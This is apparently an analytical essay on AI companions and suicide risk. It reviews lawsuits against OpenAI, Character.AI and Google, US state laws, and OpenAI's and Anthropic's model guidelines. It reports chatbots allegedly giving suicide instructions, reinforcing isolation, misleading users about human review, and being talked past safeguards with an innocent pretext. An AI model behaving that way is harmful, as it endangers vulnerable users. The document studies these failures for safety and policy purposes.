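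The Raines allege that, by their own count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Both counts could be correct, and some of the 1,275 mentions may come from referrals, since a message that gives a crisis line usually mentions suicide. If each of 100 referrals mentioned it once, they would account for about 8% of the total. Neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote after a referral or mention, which is the main point in dispute.

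The case shows why counting referrals, as some tests of chatbots do, is a weak measure. A conversation with 100 referrals would score very well even if none had any effect. A human responder who had given someone a phone number ten times without effect would try something else, and a 988 counsellor who judged the risk imminent would eventually have to send help without consent. ChatGPT had no equivalent step at the time, and OpenAI did not introduce notifications for parents until five months after Adam's death.

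It is harder to tell whether the relationship itself weakened the referrals. After months of confiding in ChatGPT, Adam may have seen little reason to start again with a stranger on a crisis line. Or the safeguards may have been weak enough to let any user continue. The full chats could help separate these explanations. If ChatGPT urged him to seek help in the early weeks but stopped as they talked more, that would suggest that the relationship, or simply the length of the conversation, made a difference.

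### Plans that no one else heard about

Sophie Rottenberg, a health policy analyst in Washington, is the woman in NPR's account who hid her suicidal thoughts from those closest to her. Hepburn interviewed Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*. Sophie first used ChatGPT for recipes and fitness advice, and gradually came to treat it as a therapist. She gave it a therapist persona called Harry that she had downloaded from Reddit.

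In the autumn of 2024, Sophie told Harry, a ChatGPT persona, that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. She did not confide in her human therapist. As Reiley recalls the log, ChatGPT responded sympathetically and told Sophie she was brave for telling it. Reiley objects that Sophie used ChatGPT as "a release valve" so she could keep her secret from everyone else. A crisis responder might also have praised her for speaking, but would then have asked who else knew.

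Reiley believes that a human therapist who heard such a plan would have had to act, for example by alerting the authorities or discussing inpatient treatment. Therapists normally would, though the law does not always require them to. But Sophie had a therapist, and she may not have mentioned the plan because the therapist could have acted on it. Reiley herself thinks many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot cannot report them.

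What disclosure would have achieved is also uncertain. In December Sophie phoned her parents and said she had considered taking her life. They drove to another state to fetch her, but she convinced them that it had been a passing thought. She also had unexplained physical symptoms, which the family was trying to get diagnosed. She died in February 2025. Her parents knew in those last weeks that she had been in danger, but did not know that she had earlier made a plan with a date. If they had known about the plan, they might have been less easily reassured.

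This case involved little intimacy in the sense of romance or friendship. Harry was a therapist character without a therapist's colleagues or obligations. The conflict was over privacy, which is part of both intimate companionship and ordinary therapy, though a therapist can override it in an emergency.

The complaint about Joshua Enneking describes nearly the opposite problem. Enneking asked ChatGPT what would cause a human to review his messages, and it allegedly replied that escalation to the authorities required imminent and specific plans. He then described a detailed plan, and nobody intervened. Bélisle-Pipon describes him as trying to trigger help, but the same information could help someone avoid a police visit. We can't tell from the complaint alone which he intended. In either case, ChatGPT should not have implied that a human would respond. OpenAI later confirmed, in connection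 with another user's complaint, that users cannot trigger a human review from within a chat.

When Hepburn asked Character.AI about users in crisis, the company replied that its characters are fictional and intended for entertainment. It said characters with words such as "therapist" in their names carry an extra warning against relying on them for professional advice. Reiley was unconvinced, because companionship ordinarily includes telling someone your troubles. Her argument seems right for a product that invites people to confide in it. Calling the product entertainment may affect what its maker promised, but users' disclosures are just as predictable.

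### Cases that intimacy explains less well

In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was only suffering. The main accusation is that ChatGPT discussed subjects he was not mature enough to handle, which is a problem of age and content. The account describes no romance, no ignored referral and no secret plan.

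His lawyers stress that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. But people can hide distress well, as Sophie Rottenberg did, so the fact that no other cause is known is weak evidence that ChatGPT was responsible.

Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His family alleges in their complaint that he got past its safeguards by giving an innocent reason for a dangerous question. A chatbot with no persona or memory could make the same mistake, so a general safety failure explains the allegation better than role conflict does.

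In the seven complaints that Bélisle-Pipon analysed, the plaintiffs compare such failures with ChatGPT's strict refusal to reproduce copyrighted songs and books. He concludes that companies are technically able to build firm safeguards when they have enough reason to. That is a good argument for refusing to give dangerous information, but not for ending the conversation. Unlike someone asking for song lyrics, a suicidal user could lose something important if ChatGPT stops replying, because they may have told no one else how they feel.

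Google faces similar claims over Gemini. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) covers a suit alleging that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan how to kill herself. Such help would be dangerous whether she regarded Gemini as a friend or a search engine. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) places an earlier wrongful-death suit, from March 2026, among cases in which families allege that chatbots worsened mental health crises or reinforced delusions. A crisis responder's job also includes contradicting the user, and a chatbot that agrees with a delusion fails to do this, whether or not it shows affection.

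### What the courts have decided

The only substantive ruling Moen found came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway let most of the claims proceed but did not decide whether any of them was true.

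Under Florida law, someone is not normally liable for another person's suicide, but a hospital can take on a duty to prevent it when a patient enters its custody. Garcia accepted that Character Technologies never had physical custody of her son, Sewell. Her lawyers argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but Judge Conway noted that they had cited no authority for this. She instead found a duty because the defendants had released a product with a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Her reasoning treated the company more like a manufacturer than like a therapist or partner, and the duty did not depend on how close Sewell felt to a character.

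Conway also ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms. The distinction between defects and expression is hard to apply to a companion, because training a model to be affectionate is a design choice, but users encounter the affection only as words. The law professor Goldman called the distinction illusory in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

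The company's main defence was that the First Amendment's protection of speech gives users a right to receive what the characters say. Conway allowed it to make that argument on users' behalf but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. Courthouse News reported that she had said the models are not speech, which goes further than her order does. Goldman thought even her more cautious position was plainly wrong. He argued that strings of words are speech and that the real question is who is speaking. He also pointed out that Google had not yet been able to present evidence about safety measures taken after its early warnings.

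Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the claim for deceptive trade practices, partly because characters allegedly insisted that they were real people. Garcia had also complained about characters posing as therapists, but Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed they were licensed.

A trial might have tested all this, but the parties reached a settlement in principle in January 2026. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expected lengthy litigation to follow. Moen reports that Garcia and her co-plaintiff ended their case with prejudice on 15 October, so they cannot bring it again. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month. The docket does not give the terms of Garcia's settlement. A settlement is not an admission of fault, since a company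 may pay to avoid the cost, publicity and risk of a trial even if it thinks it would win.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs, possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. By the company's own account, the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, but the filing does not show that they alone would have caused it.

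Character.ai hopes to complete a sale by the end of the year and will otherwise close the platform. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report. Attached users would lose their companions if the platform closed. A sale could give the buyer the company's record of what people told its characters, presumably including suicidal thoughts. A coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the business or its user data must address safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The coalition reserved the right to object but has not formally opposed a sale.

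States have also begun to sue OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Florida did so in June 2026, and at least six more followed on 14 October. No court had ruled on these suits when Moen reviewed them. Consumer-protection cases usually depend on whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly, so a state may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and such a win would be little evidence that it did.

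Families continue to sue. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). A coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, now brings many such suits together.

The closest precedents come from social media. In March 2026 one jury found Meta negligent for making its platforms addictive to young people, and another found it liable for misleading users and failing to protect children from exploitation. Experts interviewed by Northeastern University were surprised by the result, but thought it might be harder to prove that a chatbot was responsible for a death. A one-on-one chatbot conversation leaves a more detailed record than a social media feed, which could help either side.

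### What lawsuits can prove

Plaintiffs choose the quotations in a complaint to support their case. OpenAI says the passages the Raines quoted "require more context", according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, but it filed the fuller chats under seal, so outsiders cannot check either version. Garcia was not allowed to read everything her son had written. Her lawyers saw further messages from the minutes before he died, but Character.AI withheld them from her, claiming they were trade secrets.

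All the better-documented cases also involve other possible influences. Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder, Adam had reportedly had suicidal thoughts for years, and Sophie was ill. These facts make it very difficult to say what would have happened with a better reply or with no chatbot. The chatbots may still have contributed, because someone already at risk may be the person most affected by a bad reply.

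The number of lawsuits isn't a reliable measure of how often chatbots cause harm. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If one in 10,000 of a million such people later died for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, a hundred families searching for an explanation would find conversations about suicide, even though those conversations had not caused the deaths.

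People whom an AI companion helped through a crisis have no reason to sue, so court records leave them out. The students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts did so in a survey. But court records also omit some deaths in which a chatbot may have played a part. Reiley learned of her daughter's conversations only because a friend thought to look for them six months later. Other families may never look, may be unable to open the account, or may not want to go to court.

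Lawyers narrow the sample further. The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought all seven suits that Bélisle-Pipon analysed, and law firms such as Edelson (2026) advertise for new clients by describing who may have a claim. Firms have good reason to choose cases with striking messages and sympathetic victims. A pattern shared by several complaints may reflect the product's behaviour or the lawyers' shared theory of the case. Many of the suits also concern GPT-4o, so they are a poor guide to newer models.

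Even so, an authentic chat log can prove that a product once gave a particular reply to a particular person despite its safeguards, and it can show how a conversation developed over months. Bélisle-Pipon values the filings because they contain this evidence, which companies normally keep private. To investigate role conflict, researchers would need the full chat history, including the weeks before any crisis, and comparable histories from users who survived.

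Litigation can also force companies to disclose internal documents, including any that show whether they knew that affectionate replies made referrals less effective. In *Garcia*, Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents by August 2025, but the parties blacked out many key passages in the public filings. They settled four months before the May 2026 deadline for gathering evidence.

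## What laws and model specifications require

Courts have not yet decided what a company that makes AI companions owes a suicidal user, but lawmakers and AI developers have written rules. New York and California require companions to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, but barely address how intimate the products may become. OpenAI and Anthropic address both companionship and crisis response in their model specifications, the published documents that describe how their models should behave.

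### Which systems the state laws cover

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, as Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* explains. The New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system apparently needs all three features, because the definition joins them with "and". The definition expressly includes intimate and romantic relationships.

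Replika easily fits this description, but it is less clear whether ChatGPT does. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers a general assistant.

That argument would be harder to make in California. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed in October, covers any system that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts chatbots used *only* for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. A general assistant with memory probably falls within the law, whatever its maker designed it for.

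The difference matters because most people who confide in AI seem to use general assistants. If a New York court accepted the exemption, the maker of a general assistant would have no duty under the companion law, even if someone had treated the assistant as a partner for months.

New York's definition also gives companies an incentive to keep their products from asking unprompted questions about users' feelings. A product that never asks them might not be covered by the law, but a good crisis responder sometimes has to ask.

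### What the crisis protocol must do

New York and California both prohibit companies from operating an AI companion without a crisis protocol. In New York, the protocol must include reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, and a notice that refers the user to a crisis service such as 988. California's protocol must prevent the companion from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or text service. California also requires operators to publish details of the protocol on their websites.

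These duties cover only a small part of what a crisis responder does. Someone who mentions a passing wish to be dead is entitled to the same notice as someone who has chosen a date for suicide. Neither law requires the companion to ask about intent, stay in the conversation, contact anyone or check on the user the next day.

Dana's first message might not trigger even the notice, because writing that this was their last talk is a hint and arguably not an expression of suicidal ideation. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard at least leaves room to argue that a company holding eight months of her messages should have recognized the hint.

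An operator can also comply with the law without changing how the persona behaves. If the screen shows a crisis number while the character below it begs the user to stay loyal, the operator has still provided the referral that the law requires.

California's wording raises a further problem. In an earlier version of the bill, the protocol was for "addressing suicidal ideation" expressed by a user, according to a California legislative analysis. In the final version, it is for "preventing the production" of suicide content. From July 2027, operators must also report the protocols they use to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation".

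Read literally, that could cover the question "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" 988 counsellors must ask this question, and researchers have found no sign that asking it does harm. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant to include it, since the referral they require is itself a response to suicidal ideation. A court would probably read the text as aimed at content that encourages suicide. But a cautious company lawyer might still prefer a companion that displays a phone number and changes the subject.

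### Notices and enforcement

Both laws also require notices that the companion is not human. New York operators must give one at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California operators must notify adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the companion was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI, and every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break.

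If Dana used the companion for two hours a night over eight months in New York, she would have seen about 240 notices that it is software, one at the start of each session, but never the three-hour reminder. In California she might have seen none. Neither state requires these notices to include what the companion will do if she becomes suicidal. That information would have been more useful to her than another reminder that it is software.

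| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce the law | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 per day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Other consequences | Court orders; penalties go to a suicide prevention fund | Court orders and legal fees |
| Regular reports | None | Annual, from July 2027 |

New York's attorney general can act over a missing protocol without showing that any user was harmed, but Californians who sue must show that the violation injured them. The lawsuits over chatbot deaths illustrate how difficult that is. California's law also doesn't define "per violation", so if a companion ignored 20 suicidal messages from one person, the minimum award could be $1,000 or $20,000.

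The annual reports will go to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data from them. The reports will include the number of crisis referrals but not the number of users, how many people were in danger, or whether anyone contacted the crisis service. A rise in referrals could mean more suicidal users, better detection or more false alarms.

### What California left out

California's legislators also considered regulating AI's role as an intimate companion. An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to a legislative committee analysis. Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics, California supported that version, and an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it. Self-reporting later replaced the audits, and some groups withdrew their support, according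 to a later analysis.

The final law does not ban engagement rewards. An operator may therefore encourage an adult to depend on a companion, as long as the companion refers the adult to a crisis line in a crisis. New York's law doesn't restrict this either. It mentions intimacy only to define which products need a protocol.

Both states have considered stricter rules for children. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis covers SB 300, which proposed changes to SB 243's rules on sexual content for minors. A bill in the New York State Senate proposed banning companion features considered unsafe for minors. Starting with children is reasonable, but adults accounted for four of the six deaths compared in the previous section.

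### Forbidding therapy while requiring a crisis response

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids companies to offer AI therapy to the public. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make treatment decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

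Other states set different limits the same year. Nevada prohibited companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI and restricted the sale of what users tell them.

A company can obey both a ban on therapy and a duty to respond to suicidal users, because referring someone to a crisis line does not treat them. Obeying both is harder when the companion does more than refer. Illinois defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve a person's mental health, and almost any sympathetic reply might do that. Whether the ban applies would probably depend on what the company offers and how long the help continues.

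Asking Dana whether she is suicidal, giving her a number to call and staying with her until her sister arrives all look like emergency help. Treating her hopelessness over a series of conversations looks like therapy, and so does offering a character called Therapist that invites users to describe their symptoms. The psychologists' code makes a similar distinction for emergencies.

Safety planning falls between therapy and ordinary support, because clinicians developed it for suicidal patients but a friend could help write the plan. A company that feared it counted as therapy might tell its companion to give only a crisis line number. Legislators could prevent that by stating in any ban on AI therapy that a companion may ask about suicide, keep talking with the user and help with a safety plan.

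The laws are most in tension over detection. New York requires operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts, while Illinois forbids therapists to use AI to detect mental states. These laws apply to different people in different states, so they do not strictly conflict. But an Illinois therapist who wanted clients to have a chatbot between sessions would face a dilemma, because a safe chatbot would have to detect when a client was suicidal.

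In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike AI that required a much more active response to crises. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also barred companies from making the replacement of users' social relationships a design goal, and required them to remind users to pause after two hours. It therefore regulated both the intimate role and the crisis role, which neither American companion law does for adults.

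Human takeover would be expensive for a very large service. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending half an hour with each of them would take 600,000 hours a week, or about 17,000 people working 35 hours each. The Chinese draft had a narrower trigger, so it would require fewer staff, but compulsory contact with a relative could discourage people from saying anything explicit about suicide.

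### How OpenAI ranks its instructions

The state laws put their duties on whoever operates the companion. If that company has licensed its model from OpenAI, the user's safety also depends on which of the operator's instructions the model will refuse to follow. OpenAI (2025) answers this in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec by giving each instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them.
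2. System rules come from OpenAI, which may vary them by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer instructions come from companies that build on the model.
4. User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
5. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly allowed swearing.

A companion app's persona is a developer instruction. The developer might instruct the model to play Dana's girlfriend and never leave the role. Under a root rule in the 2025 Spec, the model should offer safety-critical advice to someone in imminent danger, even if a developer or user has told it not to. Under another, it should respond to suicidal thoughts with empathy and urge the person to seek help. The model can keep the girlfriend's name and manner, but it should not follow a developer's instruction to ignore the danger.

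The same version introduced a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which directly limits the intimate role by discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. An OpenAI model would clearly breach this section if it told a user "You don't need anyone else", as Replika told a simulated user.

OpenAI has reinforced this outside the Spec. In October 2025, it announced that it had added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It also trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

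Ranking instructions by their source works well when a company's wishes conflict with safety, but it is less useful when two of the user's own wishes conflict. Suppose Dana writes in March, "If I'm ever suicidal, make me call my sister," and in November, "Tell no one." Under the 2025 Spec, the later instruction replaces the earlier one because both are at the same level. Root rules still require the model to offer help, but the ranking gives no extra weight to the request she made when she was calmer.

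The Spec also lacks a good general answer for conflicts between root principles, where the model should "default to inaction". That is sensible if the action is deleting files or sending money. But saying nothing could be the worst choice in a suicidal crisis, so OpenAI would do better to make an explicit exception.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the levels of authority remain essentially the same, but that the explanation of root rules puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm.

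One passage in the revision is closely relevant to Dana's two requests, although its example is an angry email. The passage says a model should consider how a user might feel after reflection and can help the user think again. However, the model should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". This would let the companion remind Dana what she asked for in March and explain the reasons for concern, but it would count against messaging her sister on the assumption that Dana will be grateful tomorrow.

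That is a defensible way to treat most adults, but crisis services such as 988 make an exception when someone may die before there is time to reflect.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Model Spec's new value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Friends are expected to keep confidences, while counsellors are expected to explain that they cannot keep some of them. A companion model still has to know which norm applies when the user regards it as a friend and the company expects it to respond like a counsellor.

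OpenAI also added a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) considers it the most interesting part for organisations using ChatGPT's memory. As Mowshowitz summarises the advice, models should work context in naturally where possible, but should not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of a request, or reveal private information. This could help a companion connect Dana's "last talk" with weeks of poor sleep. In a crisis, though, it should probably tell her which messages raised concern, so that she can correct a mistake.

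The revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style, leaving more to users' preferences. Mowshowitz regrets that it also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, because he does not think loving humanity is a matter of style. For companions, the larger effect may be to give users who prefer constant affection a stronger claim to it, within the limits on reliance.

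### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI avoids much of the role conflict for users under 18 by removing the romantic role. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the model may not engage in first-person romantic or sexual roleplay with them, even in fiction. A separate system estimates which accounts belong to teenagers and applies the stricter rules to them.

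OpenAI also tells the model to take extra care when talking to teenagers about several subjects, including suicide, romantic roleplay and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". The last item is the clearest sign in OpenAI's rules that a confidant's loyalty can endanger someone. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in August 2026 the company clarified what counts as an appropriate relationship with a teenager and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A companion that followed that heading would tell Dana it cannot phone anyone.

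Different rules apply once a user turns 18. OpenAI has good reason to let adults choose romantic fiction, but much less reason to limit the warning about secrets to teenagers, because keeping a secret about suicide is no safer for an adult.

### Anthropic's constitution and the five questions

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's character and judgement. It lets business customers, called operators, give Claude another name and personality. They can restrict what Claude helps with but cannot make it act against the user. Whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

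The constitution allows people to rely on Claude for emotional support. Claude should consider whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection, and should also help them find other support. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend is good for them, not because they feel compelled to.

The table compares the two developers' answers with the state laws. "Silent" means the law has no rule on the question. The OpenAI column combines the 2025 Spec with the rules for teenagers.

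| Question | California | New York | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May it act as a romantic partner? | Silent for adults; limits on sexual content for known minors | Not prohibited; romance is part of the definition | Not with under-18s; more latitude for adults | Operators may set a persona |
| May it foster emotional reliance? | Silent | Silent | No | Only if the user would endorse it on reflection |
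| What must it do when life is at risk? | Refer to crisis services | Detect, address and refer | Offer safety advice and urge the user to seek help | Direct to emergency services or give basic safety information |
| Does a persona give way? | Silent | Silent | Yes, to root rules | Yes, to the emergency duty |
| Can a business customer switch the duty off? | No, the operator must have a protocol | No, the operator must have a protocol | No | No |

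The other large companies have published less about the two roles together. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app bar content that gives instructions for suicide. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, which removed the relationship for its youngest users but did not settle how a character should treat an adult in crisis. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a leaked internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

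The two state laws list a responder's duties but do not address the conflict between the two roles. OpenAI and Anthropic address parts of it. Both let emergency help override a persona, and both worry about isolation. But these rules mostly cover what takes priority when an instruction is dangerous. They help less when the danger comes from the relationship itself, such as when a user hides a plan because she fears losing her companion, or takes a referral as a breakup.

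### Judgement or a fixed rule

Developers have reasons for leaving much of a crisis conversation to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) reserves fixed rules for high-stakes situations and argues that they are the wrong tool for many other conflicts. The 2025 version adds that defaults make a model more predictable than deriving every answer from broad principles would, and still let developers adapt the model.

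Anthropic's constitution considers the effect of training Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional subject, even when this does the person no good. Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and this could affect its behaviour elsewhere. This is a prediction about how models generalise, but the rule would have obvious drawbacks even if the prediction were wrong. For example, a companion following it would suggest therapy again to the woman who had already said she could not afford it.

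A fixed rule can also be too crude to distinguish degrees of danger. If every mention of suicide produces the same notice, a user whose brother died by suicide sees it when she talks about his death, and someone with frequent passing thoughts of suicide sees it every night. Both may learn to avoid mentioning suicide.

Yet Anthropic's criteria for firm limits support setting some for companion AIs that respond to crises. Its constitution favours firm limits when mistakes would have severe consequences, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, and when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. A suicidal crisis meets the first condition. Transluce, an independent evaluator, published evidence for the second in August 2026, after simulating more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but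 still sometimes struggled with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. A companion's persona is a continuous roleplay, which is one of the settings where the models' judgement was less reliable.

The third condition also applies. Users can write a persona's instructions, and someone who wants no interference can tell the character never to mention a crisis line. If a model weighs each such request on its merits, a user can persuade it to make one reasonable-sounding exception after another until it no longer helps, much as Dr N made his concessions to Jenny.

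Teaching a model judgement also takes good examples, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest ones are often too easy. Many of the new examples in the Spec have several independent reasons for the same answer, so they don't show what the model should do when its principles conflict. A case like Dana's, in which an adult with a plan asks a trusted companion to keep it secret, would be more instructive.

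The best fixed rules would be few and leave the wording open. A companion should never promise to keep a danger to life secret, claim that help is coming when it is not, or discourage a suicidal user from contacting someone safe. No persona, user or business customer should be able to remove its duty to ask about suicide and offer a way to get help. The model could still decide how to ask, whether to repeat a crisis line number the user already has, and when to let the user tell their story first.

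Rules of this kind are also easier to enforce. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Outsiders cannot easily show that a model has failed to use good judgement, but they can run several hundred simulated conversations in which a user asks for secrecy and count how often the companion agrees.

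## Ways to combine or separate the roles

Even if emergency help takes priority over the persona, a product team must still decide what the user will see in a crisis. Companies have five main options, and many use several at once. The companion can stay in character and refer the user to help, or it can drop the character and speak plainly as an AI. A different model can take over. The company can bring in a helpline or someone the user chose in advance. It can also limit intimacy from the start, so that a crisis has less of a relationship to disrupt.

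### Staying in character

In one arrangement, software scans messages for signs of suicidal thinking and triggers a referral while the character carries on talking. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) describes how its companion Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and directs them to local services through ThroughLine's directory of helplines. The small companion app flrt ai adds a card with hotline numbers to the chat, which the user can dismiss but which returns if they show new signs of distress. According to the app's *Safety & Crisis Support* page, the persona also has instructions to respond with empathy and mention the helplines in its reply. In Anthropic's Claude app, a banner similarly offers crisis services while Claude continues a supportive conversation.

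If the companion keeps talking while the app shows a card or banner with a crisis line number, the user keeps the listener they trusted and gets the number even if the character doesn't give one. The best-known evidence in favour is a small group of students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts. But 404 Media reported that, when those students were surveyed, Replika was already sending hotline links to users who seemed suicidal, so the links, the companionship or neither may have helped.

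This design is only as safe as the character's replies. Nomi's chief executive wanted his companions to stay in character and decide how to help. USC Viterbi's *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (2025) describes the criticism that followed after one companion gave a user explicit suicide instructions and the company said it did not want to "censor" the companion. A hotline card cannot make up for such a reply. An affectionate character can also make the card look unnecessary, because the user already has someone to talk to.

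### Dropping the character

flrt ai's persona will break character if safety requires it. The user then sees the same name but a different voice, which describes itself as software and says where to find people who can help. The advantage is honesty. A character who writes "I'm right here" may leave the user believing that someone is, and only a plain statement corrects that.

Replika users have experienced such changes without warning. In IBTimes UK's *Mental Health and AI*, a Replika told its user that it was an AI language model with no emotions but could still offer companionship. The user replied that the Replika was just badly written code. A man named Lampert said that on some days the app's personality changes made him quit, and that he could imagine this being a huge problem for someone who really needed help.

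The most extreme way to separate the roles is to end the conversation. Matchwell, a small product that offers "digital twins" as companions, blocks the twin's replies when it detects self-harm and shows crisis numbers instead, according to its *Safety Protocols* (2025). Replika tells users in a crisis to exit the app and call emergency services. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports a similar policy at Google in February 2026. If a message to Gemini seemed very likely to concern suicide, the system would redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

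### The risk of abandonment

Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in a crisis may itself harm them by abandoning them. The user has just taken the risk of telling someone, who then leaves. A sudden change in the companion's voice could feel much the same to a user who thinks of it as a partner.

A model can also withdraw without any such policy. In Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. They disclosed seven risk factors, such as a past suicide attempt or hopelessness, one at a time to the open model OLMo-2-32b and annotated its 829 replies. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, but it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of replies. It was about one-sixth as likely to do this after the seventh disclosure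 as after the first. The study tested a single model from 2025, and the therapists were acting. Still, a person who had just disclosed a suicide attempt might well take a kind reply with no further question as a rejection.

Ordinary business rules can also prevent a system from responding to a crisis. In early 2025, Hepburn tested Claude by typing that she was suicidal and needed help right now. The app answered that she had reached her message limit until one o'clock.

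The opposite danger is that a warm, always available character keeps the user from turning to anyone else. Researchers have not compared this risk with the risk that the user feels deserted, but the two seem to have different causes, so a company may be able to reduce both. The experience of Dalenberg's trauma patients suggests that a user feels deserted mainly when contact ends without an explanation. A character keeps the user from other help when it presents itself as all the support the user needs.

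A companion could keep its name, warmth and memory but suspend the fiction, including storytelling, jealousy and declarations of love, until the danger has passed. It could say, "I'm not going anywhere, but I need to be very direct with you now." Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, found support for this approach in 26 interviews with parents and experts in developmental psychology. The interviewees read real conversations between young people and companions, and favoured "soft stops" over abrupt refusals. However, they were judging other people's chats, and young users might feel differently.

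### Handing over to another model

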